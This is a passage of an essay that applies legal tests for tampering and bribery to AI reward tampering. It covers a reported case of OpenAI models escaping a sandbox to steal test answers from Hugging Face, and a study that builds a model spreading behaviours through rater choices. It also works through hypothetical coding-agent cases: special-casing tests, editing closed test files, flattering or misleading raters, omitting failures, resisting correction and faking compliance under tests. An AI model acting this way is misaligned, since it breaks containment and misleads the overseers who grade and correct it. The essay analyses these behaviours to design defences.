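Some of the early evidence came from artificial set-ups. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) describes as background a 2024 experiment in which language models altered files that defined their reward, but nobody used those files in training.

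In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran them in a sandbox meant to have no internet access and turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI reports that two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, got around the sandbox's controls and broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. OpenAI describes the break-ins as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test.

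Willison (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the research model broke in to steal the answers to the test, which came from a set of 898 tasks based on real software flaws. *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, who thought the agent had cheated rather than gone rogue.

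Stealing answers does not fit neatly into the classification. A student who breaks into the examiner's office and copies the answer key leaves the mark sheet untouched, and the answers are correct. The channel test handles this case more easily, because the sandbox was meant to keep the models away from outside systems.

Hahm and colleagues studied a less obvious problem, which they call alignment tampering. Developers often train a language model on comparisons. The model writes several answers to a prompt, raters pick the better ones only from these, and training makes similar answers more common.

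For their main experiment, Hahm and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to respond in two ways to prompts containing the words "can you". About half the time it would write a good answer that mentioned "AI", and the rest of the time a poor answer that did not. They collected four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and used the best and worst for training.

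Only the better answer mentioned AI in 41.21 percent of these pairs, and only the worse one did in 0.12 percent. Human raters produced a similar pattern. After training, the share of answers mentioning AI rose from 19.4 percent to 100 percent. GPT-4.1 did not favour the word itself, since it chose the answer without it 79.4 percent of the time when two answers were otherwise similar. When Hahm and colleagues instead tied quality to brand promotion, political propaganda or self-preservation, picking the highest-scoring answers favoured those themes too.

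Hahm and colleagues deliberately built a model that behaves this way, and they say it is an open question whether ordinary training would produce one. They distinguish alignment tampering from reward tampering because alignment tampering spreads an unwanted behaviour instead of maximising the reward.

The model uses the route the developer provided and doesn't need to lie to the raters, so it can pass the channel and means tests. The closest legal case is Cargill's wheat squeeze, in which one company controlled the short sellers' alternatives. The government exposed the squeeze by looking at prices elsewhere, and a developer could similarly mix in answers from an unrelated model. Changing only the grader may not be enough. Hahm and colleagues tried four independent automatic graders, none of which favoured the word, but the word still became more common because the good answers contained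 it.

### Seven ways to get a better score

Suppose a company lets its coding agent edit the payroll program and write one summary for the rater. The test files and grading script are closed to the agent, and the company forbids it to use deception, threats or payments. To apply the effect test, the company compares the agent's score with the score that fresh tests and a fully informed rater would give. To apply the relationship test, it considers how much the rater depends on what the agent tells them.

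| What the agent does | Channel | Means | Effect | Relationship | Legal comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the overtime formula | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Ana's precedent |
| Writes code that gets only the test timesheets right | Passes | Fails if the agent presents it as a repair | Fails | Not relevant | Volkswagen's software |
| Edits a test file | Fails | Fails if the agent hides it | Depends on whether the new amounts are right | Not relevant | Omar's odometer |
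| Gives the rater a true and relevant explanation | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes if the rater can check it | Nora's traffic study |
| Flatters the rater | Passes | Passes | Fails if the grade rises | Suspect if the rater relies on the agent | *Hall v Hall* |
| Misleads the rater | Passes | Fails | Usually fails | More serious if the rater cannot check | Misleading a witness |
| Openly asks the company for a different scoring rule | Passes | Passes | Depends on whether the new rule measures the work better | Suspect if the company relies on the agent's advice | *Sierra Club v. Costle* |

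Under all the tests, an honest repair is acceptable and secretly putting wrong amounts into a test file is not. Most other cases are harder to decide.

**Special-casing.** Suppose the payroll program is tested on 20 timesheets. The agent writes code that recognises those timesheets and returns the right pay for each, but leaves the faulty formula in place for all others. The program passes all 20 tests, though it might get only five of 20 new timesheets right. The agent passes the channel test because it edited only the payroll program.

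Everitt and colleagues might call this gaming, because the tests are intact. One could also call it input tampering, because the test results no longer depend on how the program treats ordinary timesheets. The Clean Air Act avoids a similar dispute by banning the removal of emission controls in one clause and defeat devices in another. The company can likewise forbid special-casing without calling it tampering. It could borrow the functional definition of a defeat device and ban code that makes pay less accurate in ordinary use than in the tests. That would still allow legitimate special cases, such as a higher rate on public holidays.

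**Correcting a test.** The company should probably forbid the agent from correcting a wrong amount in a closed test file, even though the correction passes the effect test. As with Omar's odometer, anyone who later reads the file will assume nobody has changed it. The agent also gains from the edit and may be wrong about the amount. But a strict rule is reasonable only if the agent can report the error, much as the owner of a repaired odometer can post a notice on the door frame.

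The law of wills lets a nephew flatter his aunt, and the company could likewise expect its raters to resist compliments. But a model may produce thousands of different compliments during training, which reinforces whichever ones work. A phrase that raises the average grade by even a tenth of a point can become more common. The company therefore has a better reason than a court to apply the effect test. It can do so without banning politeness, by removing the compliments from a sample of summaries, giving the two versions to different raters and comparing the grades.

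**Misleading the rater.** Suppose the agent says in its summary that it checked the public holidays, its log shows that it did not, and the program happens to handle them correctly. A fully informed rater might give the same grade, so the agent could pass the effect test. The means test is better here, because a rater who believes the summary won't look for the next mistake. The company can apply it by comparing the summary with the log, without deciding what the agent believed. Omissions should also count, as they do in the federal definition of misleading conduct. An agent that reports 18 successful tests and leaves out two failures misleads the rater, even if everything it reports is true.

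An agent that thinks the payroll tests ignore night shifts should be able to tell the company and ask for a new rule, much as a coal company could tell the EPA about its reserves. It should not ask the rater to overlook night shifts while the rater is grading its work. The request should be on a record that other people can read. If nobody at the company understands payroll law well enough to judge the request, the company needs outside advice, as the wives in *Etridge* needed a solicitor.

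So a workable definition would use different tests for measurements and for people. An agent tampers with a measurement if it alters or gets around a component that the developer has closed to it, even if the result is more accurate. It tampers with a decision-maker if it deceives, threatens or pays that person. The developer can then use the effect test to look for what this definition misses, such as special-casing, effective flattery and the rigged choices in Hahm and colleagues' experiment. The relationship test is more useful for deciding where to demand more evidence than as part of the definition.

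### What law can assume and training cannot

Legal rules on tampering start with a known decision-maker, such as a judge, whose role is established before anyone tries to bribe her. In AI training, the company has to decide what belongs to the reward process, and it may leave something out.

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare reward functions to contracts. Both are incomplete because designers can't foresee everything and some things are too costly or difficult to specify. People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom supply the missing terms. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore a vase in its path, but a human mover would know not to break the vase, even if the contract mentioned only boxes.

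Today's language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people expect, so a model could probably explain why breaking into another company's servers is wrong. But if its score depends only on its answer to a task, training may reward the break-in anyway.

People are also entitled to fair warning of what the law forbids, and under the rule of lenity courts resolve any remaining ambiguity in the defendant's favour. The company training an AI system can use a different default. A jury can't decline to decide merely because the case is close, but if the company can't tell whether a summary misled the rater, it can leave that attempt out of the training data and neither reward nor penalise it.

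Deterrence may not carry over to AI either. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) doubts that sanctions such as disabling an agent or confiscating its assets would make it obey the law. Developers may not want to build in sanctions that cost them money, people may be unable to disable an agent more capable than they are, and an agent's motivations may differ so much from a person's that the threat has no effect.

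A penalty during training changes the system directly, so it doesn't depend on fear, but it only works against tampering the company detects. Suppose an honest repair earns 8 points and a tampered test earns 10, or nothing if the company detects it. If the chance of detection is *p*, tampering earns 10 × (1 − *p*) on average, so honest work scores higher once *p* is above 20 percent. But if the company forgot to provide the tax tables, an honest repair is impossible and earns nothing, so tampering scores higher on average unless detection is certain.

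Partial detection may also teach the agent, over time, to tamper in ways the company doesn't notice. If 100 attempts involve tampering and the company catches only the 70 crude ones, training makes crude tampering rarer but rewards the other 30 attempts. Criminals also learn from other people's arrests, but courts don't reward undetected crimes the way training rewards undetected tampering.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares specifying an AI system's goals to writing laws without loopholes. People work hard to satisfy the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. Kolt cites the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines giving an AI system the world's financial data and laws and telling it to make as much money as it legally can. Schneier expects it to find legal loopholes, including some that people would never notice.

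### Presumptions, disclosure and appeals

Despite these differences, law has plenty of experience with people who exploit its rules, and it rarely relies on the wording of a prohibition alone. Kolt notes that law has dealt for centuries, with mixed results, with corporations and governments, which also have abilities that no individual has.

When one side controls the evidence, courts and legislators often use a presumption. The company could presume tampering whenever part of the agent's log is missing, as the court in *Armory* presumed that the missing stones were the finest. A mistaken presumption would be less unfair to the agent than it could be to Lena, who might have moved in after somebody put the magnet on her meter. It would still do some damage, because an agent that loses points for honest work near the test files may learn not to fix anything there.

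Disclosure is also easy to copy. The company could keep every message from the agent to the rater in a file, like the EPA's docket, that a second reviewer can read.

Independent road tests exposed Volkswagen's software. Similarly, the company training the agent can keep some timesheets where the agent cannot access them and change them regularly. OpenAI says the safeguards on its released products would have flagged the Hugging Face break-in as unsafe, which suggests that a suitable check existed but was not running where it was needed.

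Unlike these measures, a right of appeal would help an agent that has an impossible task. The agent could stop work, report that the tax tables are missing and attach a list of the files it received. A separate reviewer, with a human as the final authority, would then decide whether the complaint was correct.

The agent may appeal whenever a task is hard. One solution is to make it state the probability that the reviewer will uphold the appeal and to penalise the squared error of its estimate.

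| Probability the agent states | Penalty if upheld | Penalty if rejected | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.57 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21 |

The agent does best by stating the true chance, so it has no reason to exaggerate. The company would also have to plant some impossible tasks and penalise the agent for not appealing them, because otherwise the agent could avoid every penalty by never appealing.

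The company could similarly ask the agent to confess any improper steps after each task, and reward accurate confessions. This reward must not affect how the agent learns to do the task. Otherwise the agent might learn to cheat in small ways so that it has something to confess.

These procedures all depend on a final reviewer, just as courts depend on judges, and that reviewer can be wrong or deceived by the agent. Random audits reduce this risk but don't remove it.

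Developers, unlike legislators, can also change what the agent gains from tampering. Everitt and colleagues describe agents that judge future plans by their current reward function. Such an agent gains nothing from rewriting the function, because it doesn't judge its plans by the new version. But if it foresees that a correction will change its later behaviour, it has a reason to prevent the correction. In the grid game, it would avoid the user and keep collecting rocks.

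A variant that ignores this effect when planning would collect diamonds as intended, without avoiding the user or touching the switches. This result assumes, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. The company would still have to choose a good reward function.

### Can AI systems learn from the law itself?

Borrowing legal tests to define tampering is part of legal alignment, a wider project to design AI systems that operate in line with legal rules, principles and methods. Kolt and colleagues survey three approaches: making systems comply with the content of the law, guiding their decisions with legal methods of interpretation, and using legal concepts and institutions as a model for solving problems of trust and control. A definition of tampering based on bribery and evidence law belongs mainly to the third. Kolt and colleagues present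 law as a "lower bound" for acceptable behaviour, not as a complete solution.

One of the survey's examples is the law of agency, which governs people who act for others and sometimes obliges them to ask for clarification. The coding agent is in that position when it finds a wrong amount in a closed test file, because the company wants both accurate tests and untouched files.

*Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) argues that people have used law too much to penalise bad AI systems and too little as something those systems can learn from. It divides alignment into four problems: keeping the system under control, settling whom it serves, working out what that person wants, and setting ethical limits. Suppose an assistant has to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on a day when a car race has pushed the price to $1,000. Legal concepts could help it interpret the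 request, stop it from favouring a hotel that pays its developer a commission, and rule out hacking the booking system to get a discount.

Asking whom the system serves is especially useful for defining reward tampering. The rater's approval matters only because the company uses it to check whether the program works. If the agent serves the company, it shouldn't treat a high grade from a confused rater as a success. A human employee would understand this, but the agent's training may have rewarded it for the grade alone.

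*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) criticises a related proposal to build AI agents that obey the law. An agent that follows the letter of the law may look for the nearest strategy that the wording permits, but one that follows its spirit has to work out the purpose of each rule, which requires the kind of moral and social judgment that the law was supposed to replace. Hernandez Delgado therefore argues that aligning AI to the spirit of the law "collapses back into value alignment", the harder problem of getting AI systems to act on human values.

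This objection is strong against using law as a substitute for values, but weaker against borrowing legal tests for tampering. An agent doesn't need a theory of justice to know that the company has closed a file. The objection applies more to flattery and special-casing, where somebody has to decide what the grade and the tests are for. That is a value judgment, but a fairly small one, and the company can make it because it chose the tests and hired the rater. The company's answer may still be incomplete, so it will need to revise the rules when the agent finds a new gap.

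Hernandez Delgado also warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law during tests and behaves differently later. Kolt similarly worries that highly capable agents might avoid obvious violations and commit hidden ones. No definition of tampering solves this problem. The company can review a random sample of the agent's ordinary work without warning, but this works only if the agent can't tell which jobs the company will review.
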